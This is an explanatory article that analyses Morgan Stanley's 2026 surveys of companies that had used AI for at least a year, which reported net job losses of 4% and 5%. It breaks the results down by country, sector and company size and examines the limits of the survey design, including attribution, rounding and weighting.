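# Morgan Stanley's finding that companies long into AI adoption report net job cuts

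## What Morgan Stanley reported and how the surveys were made

In 2026 the American investment bank Morgan Stanley published two surveys of companies that had used artificial intelligence (AI) for at least a year. Executives at these companies reported that, over the previous twelve months, AI had caused an average net loss of 4% of jobs in the first survey and 5% in the second. They also reported that productivity had risen by about a tenth, and that they had retrained staff and hired people into new positions. The net job losses were small, although the bank had forecast a few months earlier that AI might well add to employment.

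### The two waves and later restatements

The bank calls the two survey rounds Wave 1 and Wave 2. Wave 1 became public in late January 2026 through a Bloomberg story about the unusually heavy job losses that British companies reported. Insurance Journal (2026) also ran the story. Morgan Stanley published its own summary, *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026), on 5 February. Wave 2 came out in May. Its figures are available second-hand in *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock*, an article on the British currency-news site Pound Sterling Live.

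Morgan Stanley has since repeated the finding. In August, Zentner and Wolfe (2026), in *Why the biggest AI opportunity is still ahead*, told the bank's wealth-management clients that its surveys of "advanced AI adopters" point to retraining alongside some role reductions and new hiring, but they gave no new percentages. A September 2026 report repeats the finding, though it is unclear whether the report draws on a third round of interviews. The detailed figures are still those published in February and May.

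Another piece of Morgan Stanley research from the same September is a forecast of how AI will affect one group of workers. It is easy to mistake for a new wave of the survey, but it does not count jobs at companies that use AI. InternetUA's *Morgan Stanley назвав тих, хто найбільше виграє від ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian write-up of a Business Insider article, describes this work by the bank's economist Heather Berger on city dwellers with degrees and high incomes. Berger's team expects AI to take over some of their tasks, with the youngest most at risk, but still expects the group to gain from higher pay and new jobs.

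### Who ran the surveys, and for whom

AlphaWise, Morgan Stanley's in-house survey and data unit, ran both waves. The analysts who presented the results work in the bank's research department, which writes for investors, and they interpreted the answers with share prices in mind. Morgan Stanley ended its February summary with advice on which industries to favour, and suggested that staffing and education companies could profit from retraining. Rachel Fletcher, who heads the bank's sustainability research in Europe, helped write the Wave 1 report. Two weeks after the summary, she said in *AI at Work* (Fletcher, 2026), an episode of the bank's podcast, that growth at European staffing firms was at risk because AI was displacing the workers they place. She added that the fifth of European companies making the deepest headcount cuts had done better on the stock market than companies that were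 hiring more actively.

The bank also does business with the companies it studies, and it warns on the front of its research reports that this conflict of interest could affect their objectivity. *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) carries that notice and is separate from the AlphaWise surveys, though it appeared in the same month as the Wave 1 summary and uses much of the same vocabulary. It reports what the bank's own stock analysts said in December 2025 about how AI would affect some 3,600 listed companies. The analysts expected the workforce to stay stable over the next one to two years at 2,828 of them, or about four in five, to shrink at 664 and to grow at 102. These are outsiders' predictions, and "adopter" is a label that an analyst gives to a stock, whereas the AlphaWise figures come from executives describing their own companies' past year.

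### Which companies took part

The survey covered only companies that had used AI for at least a year. Fletcher said most had used it for more than two, and for that reason called the result "the most significant downside case" for jobs. Stephen Byrd, who leads the bank's thematic and sustainability research, also described it as a probable worst case. The reasoning is that companies that started later, or have not started, will have had less time to reorganise their staff around AI, so the average loss across all companies should be smaller. That seems fair for the economy at the time of the survey, but it is less reassuring about later years, when the late starters will have used AI just as long. Byrd and Fletcher also both called the numbers an early signal.

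The entry rule measures how long a company has used AI but not how extensively. A company that has run a chatbot for two years in one part of its customer service still qualifies, so the term "advanced adopters" suggests somewhat more than the rule guarantees. Zentner and Wolfe cite two figures that show how wide the gap between adoption and deep use can be. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that 88% of organisations had adopted AI, while a study of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, found that only about a fifth had AI in production or deeply embedded in their processes in 2025.

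Wave 1 surveyed 935 executives. The bank's web summary lists the countries as the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia, but the survey also covered the United Kingdom. Fletcher includes the UK among five countries and gives it the highest net job loss, at 8%. Insurance Journal reports the same countries and figure, and Pound Sterling Live repeats the figure when comparing the two waves. In the web summary, the bank also expects the worst effects in Europe, which makes little sense without the UK, since Germany's 4% loss only equalled the average for all countries. The omission is most likely a mistake, in which case the 935 include the British executives and an even split would be 187 people per country. The 935 figure applies only to Wave 1.

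The two waves covered different parts of the economy. Wave 1 took in:

- consumer staples distribution and retail (supermarkets, for example)
- real estate management and development
- transportation
- health-care equipment and services
- automobiles and components

Wave 2 turned to banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services.

Morgan Stanley chose the Wave 1 sectors because it thought they were the most likely to feel significant effects from AI soon. Three of them, retail, real estate and transportation, had topped its 2025 ranking of industries by the economic value AI could create. Wave 2 included technology hardware and semiconductors, which had been near the bottom of that ranking. The ranking was based on potential economic value, not jobs, so the slightly larger net job loss in Wave 2 does not contradict it. But the two waves covered different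 sets of sectors, and neither was a sample of the whole economy.

For the same reason, the rise from 4% to 5% does not show a trend. The two waves covered companies in completely different sectors. Their periods also overlap, because companies were asked in each wave about the preceding twelve months and the results came out only about four months apart.

### The terms, in a company of 1,000 people

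The surveys break AI's effect on jobs into three flows. Take a company that starts the year with 1,000 employees and behaves like the Wave 2 average.

It abolishes 120 positions because of AI, and these count as *eliminated* jobs. Some of the people who held them may move to other work inside the company, so there can be fewer than 120 dismissals. Another 150 people retire or resign, and the company decides that with AI it can manage without replacing them, so their jobs are *not backfilled*. Nobody is dismissed in this case, but people who would have applied for those jobs lose the opportunity. The company also makes 220 *new hires*, which the bank attributes to AI.

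The *net job change* is new hires minus eliminated jobs minus jobs not backfilled, as a share of the workforce:

220 − 120 − 150 = −50, or −5% of 1,000.

The company ends up with 950 people. The 5% net loss is the difference between 270 jobs lost and 220 added, so a modest error in either number would change the result substantially.

The same calculation for Wave 1, with 110 jobs eliminated, 120 not backfilled and 180 new hires, also gives a net loss of 50 jobs, or 5%. The bank reports 4%, but rounding could explain the difference. For example, unrounded shares of 10.8%, 11.7% and 18.1% would give a net loss of 4.4%, and all four figures would round to the published ones.

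The sum excludes retrained workers who stay with the company. In Wave 1, they made up 27% of employees over the year, a larger share than any of the three flows.

Morgan Stanley sometimes shortens the result to a net decline in "headcount", which can be misread as a fall in total employment. Suppose the company of 1,000 also opens a depot during the year and hires 80 people to staff it, for reasons unrelated to AI. It ends the year with 1,030 employees, but its net job change from AI is still −5%. The survey figure depends on *attribution*, the executive's judgement that AI caused a given cut or hire, when weak sales or high wage costs might have caused it instead. Fletcher acknowledges this difficulty for Britain, where employers were also facing higher labour costs, and says that separating AI from the wider economy "remains challenging".

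*Productivity* usually means output per worker or per hour worked. The surveys again relied on executives' own estimates of how much AI had raised it.

### What the bank had expected

The survey contradicted a forecast Morgan Stanley made in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that August that the bank estimated wide use of AI could bring S&P 500 companies net benefits of $920 billion a year, about 28% of their expected pretax earnings for 2026. The bank published its own summary, *AI Could Affect 90% of Occupations* (2025), in September.

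The 90% in that title is the share of occupations in which AI could automate or assist with at least some of the work. Michelle Weaver, a strategist at the bank, stressed in February 2026, in another episode of the podcast on which Fletcher spoke, that it is not a share of jobs lost.

The bank thought AI's net effect on the number of jobs could be positive. Its main argument was that electrification and the internet had changed which jobs existed without reducing the total. Berger, who worked on the forecast, expected AI to automate some roles, improve others and create new professions. The bank noted that companies were already appointing chief AI officers, and it predicted more work in data governance, compliance and information security.

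The forecast also attributed $490 billion of the expected benefit to agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and the other $430 billion to embodied AI, such as humanoid robots. The bank expected agentic AI to affect more occupations but not necessarily to eliminate more jobs, since workers could move to more valuable tasks. It considered robots more likely to displace workers. Few Wave 1 companies are likely to have been using humanoid robots in 2025, so the job losses they reported presumably came mostly from agentic AI, the kind the bank had considered less likely to displace workers.

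"The magnitude of net job loss surprised us," Byrd said when the Wave 1 results came out, and Morgan Stanley called the outcome unexpected because its earlier analysis had pointed to a positive effect on employment. The surprise is understandable, but the forecast already gave a reason for doubt. Fortune reported that most of the $920 billion was to come from lower payroll costs, partly through reducing headcount and not replacing people who leave. Those savings are compatible with a net gain in jobs only if enough new work arises in new professions or at other companies, and a survey of adopters would miss most of the jobs at other companies. Byrd had also said in 2025 that the full benefits would probably take many years, whereas the survey covers twelve months. A net loss in an early year at companies that use AI is therefore compatible with a later net gain for the whole economy, although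 the survey does show that the gain had not arrived on schedule at the companies best placed to report it.

On 14 April 2026, between the two survey waves, Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026) reviewed American unemployment and payroll data and reported little evidence of broad job losses. The displacement it did find was narrow and mostly among young workers in occupations that AI can easily automate, and the evidence for it weakened when the bank's economists used their own measures of automation. This does not necessarily contradict Wave 1, because the American companies in that wave reported a net job gain of 2% and the average loss came from the other countries.

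## What the surveyed companies said about jobs and productivity

Companies' answers varied widely around the average net job losses of 4% and 5%. In Wave 1, the results differed by industry and company size as well as by country. Carmakers reported far larger net losses than property companies, and companies with 501 to 1,000 employees reported far larger losses than the smallest ones.

### Both waves compared

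| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Jobs not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net job change | −4% | −5% |
| Average productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |

The Wave 1 figures come from Morgan Stanley's own summary and the Wave 2 figures from Pound Sterling Live.

New hires offset most of the job losses. For every 100 jobs lost to AI, Wave 1 companies made 78 new hires because of it, and Wave 2 companies made 81. Wave 2 still had the larger net loss because it had more of both losses and hires. Jobs lost and gained add up to 41% of the workforce in Wave 1 and 49% in Wave 2, which is a lot to attribute to one technology in a single year.

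In each wave, slightly more than half of the lost jobs were positions that companies did not refill after employees left. HRreview's *AI leaves UK 'with fewer jobs than it creates' as hiring slows* presents this as a quieter alternative to large-scale redundancies. But companies also abolished 11% or 12% of their positions outright, which would be a heavy cut in an ordinary year.

### Differences between countries

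Morgan Stanley's public pages give the net result for some countries but not the hires and losses behind it. For Wave 1, *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”*, from the trade publication ITPro, reports both hires and losses for all five countries. In this table, "jobs lost" includes both eliminated jobs and jobs not backfilled.

| Country | Jobs lost | New hires | Net job change | New hires per 100 jobs lost |
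|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23% | 15% | −8% | 65 |
| Japan | 24% | 17% | −7% | 71 |
| Germany | 24% | 20% | −4% | 83 |
| Australia | 24% | 20% | −4% | 83 |
| United States | 17% | 19% | +2% | 112 |

These numbers agree with the bank's published figures. The net results for the UK, Germany and the US match those Fletcher gives, and a simple average of the five countries comes to 22.4% of jobs lost, 18.2% new hires and a net loss of 4.2%. This supports the explanation that the bank rounded its figure to 4%. It also shows that the all-country average includes British companies, since the average net loss would be about 3% without them.

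British companies had the worst net result because they hired at the lowest rate, five points below German and Australian companies. They lost 23% of their jobs, a point less than companies in Germany, Japan and Australia. If they had hired at the all-country rate of 18%, their net loss would have been 5%. Fletcher adds that they left a high number of positions unfilled. Since their total losses were close to the average, they probably abolished slightly fewer positions outright than companies elsewhere.

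Japan's result was nearly as bad as Britain's and looks similar, with ordinary job losses and few hires. Companies in Britain and three of the other four countries reported net job losses. HRreview sets Britain's net loss "in contrast with" the other four countries, which could give the impression that only British companies lost jobs.

The net change in jobs was ten percentage points better at American companies than at British ones. Six of those points came from losing fewer jobs and four from hiring more people. American companies lost 17% of their jobs, while companies in every other surveyed country lost 23% or 24%. They hired at about the average rate, slightly less than German and Australian companies. Fletcher nonetheless says that AI-related hiring drove the American gain. eWeek's *UK Leads Major Economies in AI-Related Job Losses* (2026) similarly contrasts American companies that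 used their productivity gains to expand hiring with British companies that did not.

It is hard to tell why American companies lost so few jobs. Fletcher reports that they most often wanted AI to boost productivity, personalise their dealings with customers and speed up data analysis. Personalisation could bring in more sales, and so more work, but she gives no comparable list for the other countries. The American result fits the April review, in which Morgan Stanley's economists found that US employment had held up even in industries with high AI exposure.

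The ranking of countries changed in Wave 2. British companies again reported a larger net job loss than average, at 6%, but the gap shrank from four percentage points to one. German companies went from a 4% net loss to a 1% net gain. Wave 2 covered different sectors from Wave 1, which suggests that the results depend at least as much on which industries the bank surveys as on the country.

Pound Sterling Live gives no Wave 2 results for the US, Japan or Australia. If Wave 2 covered the same five countries in equal numbers, those three must have averaged a net job loss of nearly 7% to bring the overall figure to 5%. At least one of them would then probably have had a larger net loss than Britain. That would explain why the bank says the UK "remains among the most impacted" across the two waves, rather than that it came last in both.

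Morgan Stanley's stock analysts expected a similar gap between Europe and America. In the forecasts that Byrd and colleagues collected, they expected the workforce to shrink at 37% of European companies and 14% of North American ones. The figure for Japan was only 13%, although the Japanese companies in Wave 1 had already reported the second-largest net loss.

### Why British companies hired so little

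For Wave 1, the bank mainly pointed to the British economy. Fletcher said that higher labour costs and rising youth unemployment had weakened the labour market, which could have amplified the effect of AI. According to HRreview, employers had to pay a higher minimum wage and higher national insurance contributions, which work as a payroll tax, and economic uncertainty had made them more cautious about recruiting. According to eWeek, unemployment had risen to 5.1%, close to a five-year high, and youth unemployment had reached 15.9% in the autumn of 2025.

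This explanation fits the figures well, because high costs and uncertainty discourage hiring, and Britain differs most from Germany and Australia in hiring. But if it is right, a good part of Britain's extra loss has causes other than AI. A company that freezes recruitment because of its wage bill will also hire fewer people for AI-related work. Its net job change from AI will then look worse, even if AI has eliminated no more jobs there than at a similar company in Germany.

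The two causes can also work together. According to eWeek, Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage company in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that rising staff costs were leading more small businesses to use AI and outsourcing for work that local people used to do. In such cases AI does replace the worker, but the employer would not have turned to it if labour had been cheaper. This is one businessman's impression, and the survey does not clearly support it for small businesses in general, because the smallest companies across all countries reported a net gain in jobs.

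Rebecca Hinds, who heads a research institute at the workplace-AI company Glean, blames management. She told ITPro that British boardrooms seem especially prone to "cutting first and measuring later", perhaps because of pressure from shareholders and orders to save money. The country figures offer little support for this, since British companies lost a slightly smaller share of their jobs than German, Japanese and Australian ones. Her criticism could still apply to AI adopters in all these countries.

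In May, the bank gave more weight to AI itself. Pound Sterling Live reports that British companies had the highest productivity gain in Wave 2, which the bank's European strategists attributed to a faster spread of AI and a stronger focus on productivity. They thought this was particularly true of software and banking, where European companies had begun to mention AI-related job cuts much more often. They also said European stock markets increasingly rewarded companies for lasting headcount cuts.

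This is less convincing as an explanation for Britain's job losses. Britain's productivity gain was 10.3%, only 0.7 points above the average. In Wave 1, when its net job loss was larger, its productivity gain was probably a little below average. The reward from investors cannot explain much of the difference between Britain and Germany either, because the strategists describe it as a European pattern and German companies in Wave 2 added jobs. Companies are mentioning job cuts more often, but Morgan Stanley economist Diego Anzoategui warned in April that such mentions are "directional, not definitive proof" of additional losses.

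The weak labour market remains a plausible reason in Wave 2. Pound Sterling Live cites official figures from April 2026 that show 74,000 fewer employees on British payrolls than a year earlier and 711,000 vacancies, the fewest since 2021.

### Sectors and company size

The sectors in Wave 1 differed about as much as the countries. Automobile and components companies reported a net job loss of 10%, the largest loss among the five sectors, while real estate companies reported a net gain of 1%. If each sector counts equally, the car industry accounts for about half of the overall 4% loss, and the other four sectors average a loss of 2.5%.

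The car industry also has the most obvious cause of job losses other than AI. European car companies reported a net job loss of 13%, which Fletcher says may reflect persistently weak sales as well as cost cutting with AI.

The survey's European companies were in the UK and Germany. Transportation companies there had the smallest net job loss, at 3%, while the other sectors, including real estate, lost around 6% or 7%. The overall gain in real estate therefore came entirely from outside Europe. If the companies were spread evenly over countries and sectors, real estate companies in the US, Japan and Australia must have added about 6% to their workforces, and car companies in those countries must have lost about 8%. With an even spread, however, each European sector figure would be based on only about 75 companies, so differences of a few points between sectors could easily be due to chance.

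Company size made the biggest difference. Companies with fewer than 49 employees reported a net job gain of 4% and were the best at keeping existing staff. Companies with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net job loss of 15%, worse than any country or sector in Wave 1.

These percentages represent very different numbers of jobs. Growth of 4% adds one job at a company of 25, while a 15% cut removes more than 110 at a company of 750. If the average 4% loss gives every company the same weight, it could understate the share of all jobs lost across the surveyed companies. It could also depend heavily on one group. If a quarter of the companies had 501 to 1,000 employees, their losses would account for almost the whole 4%, and the other companies would have averaged almost no change.

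Morgan Stanley concludes that job cuts were more pronounced at larger corporations. That is true of the two groups for which it gives numbers, but a company with 750 employees is not large by stock market standards, and the bank's summary has no separate figure for companies with more than 1,000. If the survey included those companies, their net loss was smaller than the 15% in the 501 to 1,000 group, which the bank describes as the highest, so losses did not simply grow with size. If the survey left them out, the result is weak evidence about the big listed companies that most of the bank's clients invest in.

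The bank also broke down the job losses by experience and found that early-career workers were the most at risk.

### Productivity gains

Nearly half of the Wave 1 companies said AI had raised their productivity by 1% to 10%. About a third reported a gain of 11% to 20%, and 14% reported more than 20%. The remaining companies, around one in twenty, presumably saw no gain or could not give a figure, so Morgan Stanley's description of the gains as nearly universal seems fair.

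The average gain of 11.5% is a little higher than what a typical company reported, because a minority with very large gains raises it. About half of the companies reported 10% or less. If the companies in the two lower groups averaged near the middle of their ranges, the top 14% must have averaged gains of about 27%, which would account for a third of the overall average.

The gains were similar from country to country. Fletcher gives 10.8% for the United States and 10% to 11% for European companies. Germany had the smallest gain and Australia the largest. The bank's summary gives no exact figure for Australia or Japan, but if all five countries count equally, those two must have averaged nearly 13% for the overall figure to reach 11.5%. The spread was probably narrower in Wave 2, since the highest country, the UK, was less than a percentage point above the average.

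ITPro and eWeek wrongly report that British companies in Wave 1 raised productivity by 11.5%, which Morgan Stanley gives as the average for all countries. HRreview's figure of around 11% is more likely to be right, as it lies within Fletcher's range for Europe. The difference is small, but it matters for the argument about Britain because a gain of 11% would be slightly below the average for adopters rather than equal to it.

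Healthcare companies reported the largest productivity gains and real estate companies the smallest. The real estate result is a little surprising, because Morgan Stanley estimates that AI, once fully adopted, could be worth more to the sector than its expected pre-tax earnings for 2026. The surveyed companies had apparently realised little of that value.

The average gain was lower in Wave 2 than in Wave 1, which is also odd. Wave 2 included software companies and banks, whose employees work largely with code, text and data. Current AI systems handle these best, so one would expect larger gains there than at supermarkets and haulage companies. Perhaps technology executives measure productivity more strictly, or their companies had made the easiest improvements before the twelve months that the survey covered. Both explanations are guesses, and the published results do not show whether either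 is right.

Countries with larger productivity gains did not lose more jobs. German companies reported the smallest gain in Wave 1 and Australian companies the largest, yet both lost 24% of their jobs and hired the equivalent of 20%. British and American companies both reported gains of about 11%, but their net job changes differed by ten percentage points.

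## What the survey design can and cannot show

Morgan Stanley's figures record what executives believe AI did to their workforces. Their accuracy as a measure of AI's real effect depends on which companies took part, how well executives could separate AI's effect from everything else that happened that year, and how the bank averaged their answers. Each of these could distort the result, though not all in the same direction.

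### Selection of companies and sectors

The bank considers 4% a probable worst case because it surveyed only companies that had used AI for at least a year, in sectors where it expected large effects soon. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives from a broader range of companies, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment over three years.

"Worst case" may still be too strong, because the survey accepted companies that had long used AI lightly but would have excluded one that had rebuilt its customer service around AI only nine months earlier. Light users are probably common. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 734 executives, found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most companies, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. If the same is true of the AlphaWise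 companies, the 4% average combines a few that changed a lot with many that changed little, and the heavy users could have lost a much larger share of their jobs.

AI adopters also differ from other companies in ways unrelated to AI's effects. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive companies use AI more. Young companies tend to grow, and their hiring could make the net job change look better than it would from AI alone. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found that Danish adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in occupations with high AI exposure, which could make the net job change look worse.

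The choice of sectors is also a less reliable guide to AI's effects than it seems. *AI and the Economic Transition* (Gapen, Coffin and colleagues, 2026), a May presentation by the bank's own economists, sorts American occupations and industries by AI exposure, using an index that compares the tasks in each job with what AI can do. It puts motor vehicle manufacturing in the low-exposure group and real estate in the middle one. Yet in Wave 1 car companies reported the largest net job loss and real estate companies a small gain. The index may miss much of what AI does for a carmaker's engineers and office staff, or something besides AI may have eliminated many of those jobs.

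### The missing comparison group

Suppose a supermarket chain that uses AI shrinks its workforce by 4% in a year. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to AI. If a similar chain without AI shrinks its workforce by 3% over the same period, AI probably accounts for about one point of the loss. If the chain without AI grows its workforce by 2%, AI may account for the six-point difference.

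Morgan Stanley asked executives which changes AI had caused, so each of them had to imagine the past year without it. The question is reasonable when AI replaces a clearly defined task, such as transcribing phone calls, but much harder to answer when sales, wages and interest rates are changing too. The published results do not compare the surveyed companies with companies without AI.

A comparison group would not solve every problem. A chain that uses AI to lower its prices may take customers from a chain that doesn't, and the second chain may then cut jobs because of its competitor's AI. Adopters also differ from non-adopters from the start, so researchers need to account for that. Bonin and colleagues did this by comparing each company's employment with the path it was already on, and checking whether adopters fell further behind their paths than non-adopters did.

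The lack of a comparison group matters most for the ten-percentage-point gap between British and American companies. If British companies without AI also hired much less than American ones, part of that gap probably reflects differences between the two economies. Insurance Journal reports that British companies overall were cutting jobs at the fastest pace since 2020.

### Attribution

The result for European car companies depends heavily on the executives' judgement. These companies reported a net job loss of 13%, and Fletcher named persistently weak sales as a possible cause alongside cost cutting with AI. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have a net loss of 130 jobs. If weak sales accounted for 60 of those, AI would account for the other 70, or 7% of the workforce, which is about what most other European sectors reported. The published figure would be the same if weak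 sales accounted for all 130 and AI for none.

Sometimes there is no correct way to divide job losses between AI and other causes. Falling sales may force a company to save money, while AI makes it possible to do so by cutting half of the purchasing department. The company would have kept those staff if sales had held up or if it had not had AI. An executive could honestly attribute all of these job losses to AI, or all of them to weak sales.

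The bank's own descriptions differ on how directly AI caused the cuts. In its February summary, Morgan Stanley wrote that AI adoption "had led to" the elimination of 11% of jobs, whereas Fletcher said that AI "contributed to" it. If executives counted every eliminated job to which AI contributed, they counted in full many jobs that AI only helped to eliminate.

This uncertainty carries over into the overall result for Wave 1, since car companies may account for about half of the 4% loss.

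Unfilled jobs are probably harder to attribute to AI than abolished ones. Somebody has to decide to abolish a position, and usually writes down why. When an employee leaves and the vacancy stays open, there may never be a decision, and months later the executive has to judge whether the company would have filled the job without AI. The numbers also look high. If a fifth of a company's staff leave in a typical year, 12% of jobs not backfilled means that the company left three in five vacancies open because of AI. In Wave 2, with 15%, it would be three in four. Supermarkets often lose more than a fifth of their staff in a year, which makes their figures easier to believe, but for most employers this would be a drastic change in a single year. Executives probably included some vacancies that a hiring freeze would have kept open anyway.

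Executives may also have reasons to overstate AI's role in job cuts, since adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 studies in *AI & Jobs* and argues that companies have blamed AI for layoffs that corrected over-hiring during the pandemic or were meant to send a signal to investors. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) notes that more companies are attributing job losses to AI, although they still cite traditional causes far more often. But some companies have the opposite motive, since replacing people with software is unpopular. ITPro reports that the software company Atlassian denied any link between AI and its recent job cuts, and that Amazon attributed its own to reducing bureaucracy. Public statements like these are weak evidence of what executives tell a bank's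 survey unit, since they have less of an audience to please there.

Workers give a very different account from companies. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports that only 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup polling data named AI or automation as the reason. This is weaker evidence against the survey than it looks, because laid-off workers often do not know why their employer chose their jobs, and many cited restructuring or the elimination of their role, either of which could involve AI. Data on laid-off workers also omit the jobs that companies left unfilled.

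The productivity estimates depend on the same judgement, which there is some reason to doubt. In Wave 1, around 95% of executives reported a gain within some range. Yet Byrd and colleagues found that only 30% of the North American companies the bank's analysts class as adopters cited even one quantifiable effect of AI in the last quarter of 2025. These are different companies, and they may know more than they publish. Still, many of the survey's estimates probably come from general impressions rather than measurement. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article by Mark Ma, reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

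In the February summary, Byrd wrote that it was too early to say definitively that AI was one of the main forces behind recent changes in the labour market. In an April review of American data, Morgan Stanley economist Diego Anzoategui explained that AI's effect is hard to measure because the technology automates tasks but can also make workers more productive and increase demand in the industries that use it.

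### Rounding and the meaning of "new hires"

Rounding is enough to explain why the three flows in Wave 1 give a net loss of 5% while the bank reports 4%. A published 11% can stand for anything from 10.5% to 11.5%, and the other figures have the same leeway:

- smallest possible net loss: 10.5 + 11.5 − 18.5 = 3.5%
- largest possible net loss: 11.5 + 12.5 − 17.5 = 6.5%

A reported loss of 4% means an unrounded value between 3.5% and 4.5%, which lies inside this range. If the three rounding errors are independent, the net loss will be one percentage point below the sum of the rounded figures about one time in six, so the mismatch is not surprising.

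Rounding also makes the comparison between the waves less precise. The true difference between reported losses of 4% and 5% could be anywhere from almost zero to two percentage points.

A bigger uncertainty is what executives counted as new hires. The bank seems to mean people hired because of AI, since it attributes the American net gain to "more hiring due to AI" than jobs lost. Insurance Journal likewise describes hiring "as a result of the technology". But HCAMag's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* describes the British figure of 15% as new positions that companies created, while Workplace Insight's *Artificial intelligence appears to cut more jobs than it creates* calls it an increase in hiring for roles that AI affects.

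The net result depends heavily on whether unfilled jobs count as cuts. A company with 1,000 employees and the average Wave 1 figures eliminates 110 jobs, leaves 120 unfilled and hires 180 people. It has a net loss of 50 jobs if the unfilled ones count, and a net gain of 70 if they don't.

| What the 18% means | Jobs added | Net job change |
|---|---|---|
| People hired because of AI | 180 | −5% |
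| All hires, of whom 80 replaced people who left | 100 | −13% |
| An 18% rise in hiring, from a usual 100 hires a year | 18 | −21% |

In the middle row, the 80 replacements fill existing jobs, so they add nothing to the total. The other 100 hires may also have little to do with AI, for example if the company opened a new branch. In that case, AI's own net effect would be worse than −13%.

Workplace Insight almost certainly misread the bank's figures, because the bank's subtraction works only if all three are shares of the workforce, not if one is a percentage rise in hiring. The first row is the most natural reading of the bank's text, but it would mean that a supermarket chain with 1,000 employees hired 180 people in one year because of AI, far more than it could need as data specialists. Some executives probably included ordinary recruits, which would make the reported net loss too small.

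Attributing too many job losses to AI would have the opposite effect. If AI did not cause about one in five of the losses that executives attributed to it, and the hiring figure is correct, the net loss disappears. If instead a third of the 180 hires would have happened without AI, the net loss rises from 5% to 11%. Since both kinds of error are likely, the survey is stronger evidence that companies reorganised many jobs than that the total fell by 4%.

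The survey may also count moves within a company as job losses. Suppose a company abolishes an invoice clerk's job and gives the clerk a newly created job checking the output of an AI system. Its headcount stays the same, but if the executive counts the old job as eliminated and does not count the clerk as a new hire, the survey records a net loss of one job. Such moves may have been common, since companies retrained 27% of their employees. If 4% of employees moved in this way and executives counted the moves as in this example, they alone would account for the whole reported net loss.

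### Averages and company size

The bank does not say in its public summary whether its average gives equal weight to each company or to each worker. This choice could affect the result more than any other part of the calculation, because companies with fewer than 49 employees reported a net job gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 reported a net job loss of 15%.

A hypothetical survey covers 100 companies, of which 58 have 25 employees and 42 have 800. Each small company adds one job, and each larger one loses 120. If every company counts equally, the average net job change is −4%, as in Wave 1. But the small companies add 58 jobs in total while the larger ones lose 5,040, so the total workforce shrinks from 35,050 to 30,068, a loss of 14%.

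The real survey also included companies of other sizes, so 14% is not an estimate of its result. But the example shows that companies can lose an average of 4% of their jobs while their combined workforce shrinks by much more. A difference between larger and smaller companies is plausible, since Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies expected to cut more routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones expected to add more technical jobs.

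The published net loss of 4.2% seems to give each country equal weight, since it matches the simple average of the five results. But the United States has about half of all workers in these countries, and its companies reported a net gain. Weighting countries by workforce would reduce the average net loss to about 2%. Weighting by company size, however, would probably make the loss larger.

Chance could also have affected the results. The bank's public summaries give no margin of error, but a rough one can be calculated by assuming that the 935 companies were a random sample and that their net job changes typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points (the standard deviation). The margin of error for the overall result would then be about 1.3 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 4% loss. For a single country with 187 companies, the margin would be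 nearly three points. The American net gain of 2% would then be compatible with no change, but the gap between American and British companies would still be too large to attribute to chance.

### From the surveyed companies to the whole economy

A 4% net loss at the surveyed companies is not a 4% loss of all jobs. If companies like these employed 20% of all workers, which is an assumed share, and the others did not change, total employment would fall by

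0.20 × 4% = 0.8%.

The share of workers is hard to estimate. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of research by the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American companies used AI in late 2025 and early 2026 and employed 32% of workers. A 32% share would put the loss at about 1.3% of total employment. But many of these companies had used AI for less than a year or were in other sectors, so a smaller share seems more reasonable.

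Britain offers a rough test, because its companies reported the largest net loss in Wave 1, at 8%. If we again assume that companies like those surveyed employ 20% of workers, Britain would have lost 1.6% of its jobs, or almost half a million out of some 30 million employees. The official figures that Pound Sterling Live cites show a fall of 74,000 over a year. The periods do not match exactly, and many people who lost a job at one company will have found work at another. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that such companies employ far fewer than 20% of British workers, or that executives attributed too many job losses to AI.

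Gapen and colleagues estimate that AI has raised the US unemployment rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. A loss of 0.8% of all jobs would raise it by nearly 0.8 points if nobody affected found other work or stopped looking. The estimate is consistent with the survey, whose American companies reported a net job gain, but it is a good reason not to apply the five-country average to the American economy.

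### Strengths of the design

The survey does some things better than the usual sources on AI and jobs. It separates abolished jobs from unfilled ones, which a count of layoffs would miss. It also reports hiring separately, which shows that British and German companies differed mainly in how many people they hired. Many business surveys give only a net balance, the share of companies that report an increase minus the share that report a decrease, which counts a company that cuts one job the same as a company that cuts a thousand. S&P Global, for example, published a balance of −2 points for the effect companies expected AI investment to have on employment over the next year.

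Asking about the past twelve months is also safer than asking for predictions, because executives should at least know whether jobs disappeared, even if they can misjudge why. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount, but only 14% of respondents reported a reduction a year later.

The entry rule is also useful, although it makes estimates for the whole economy less reliable. Effects on jobs should appear first at companies that have used AI for some time, and in a general sample, companies that have barely started could hide them. Because the bank surveyed several countries in the same way, some errors should cancel out in comparisons. If British and German executives exaggerated AI's role equally, the difference between their answers would still be informative.

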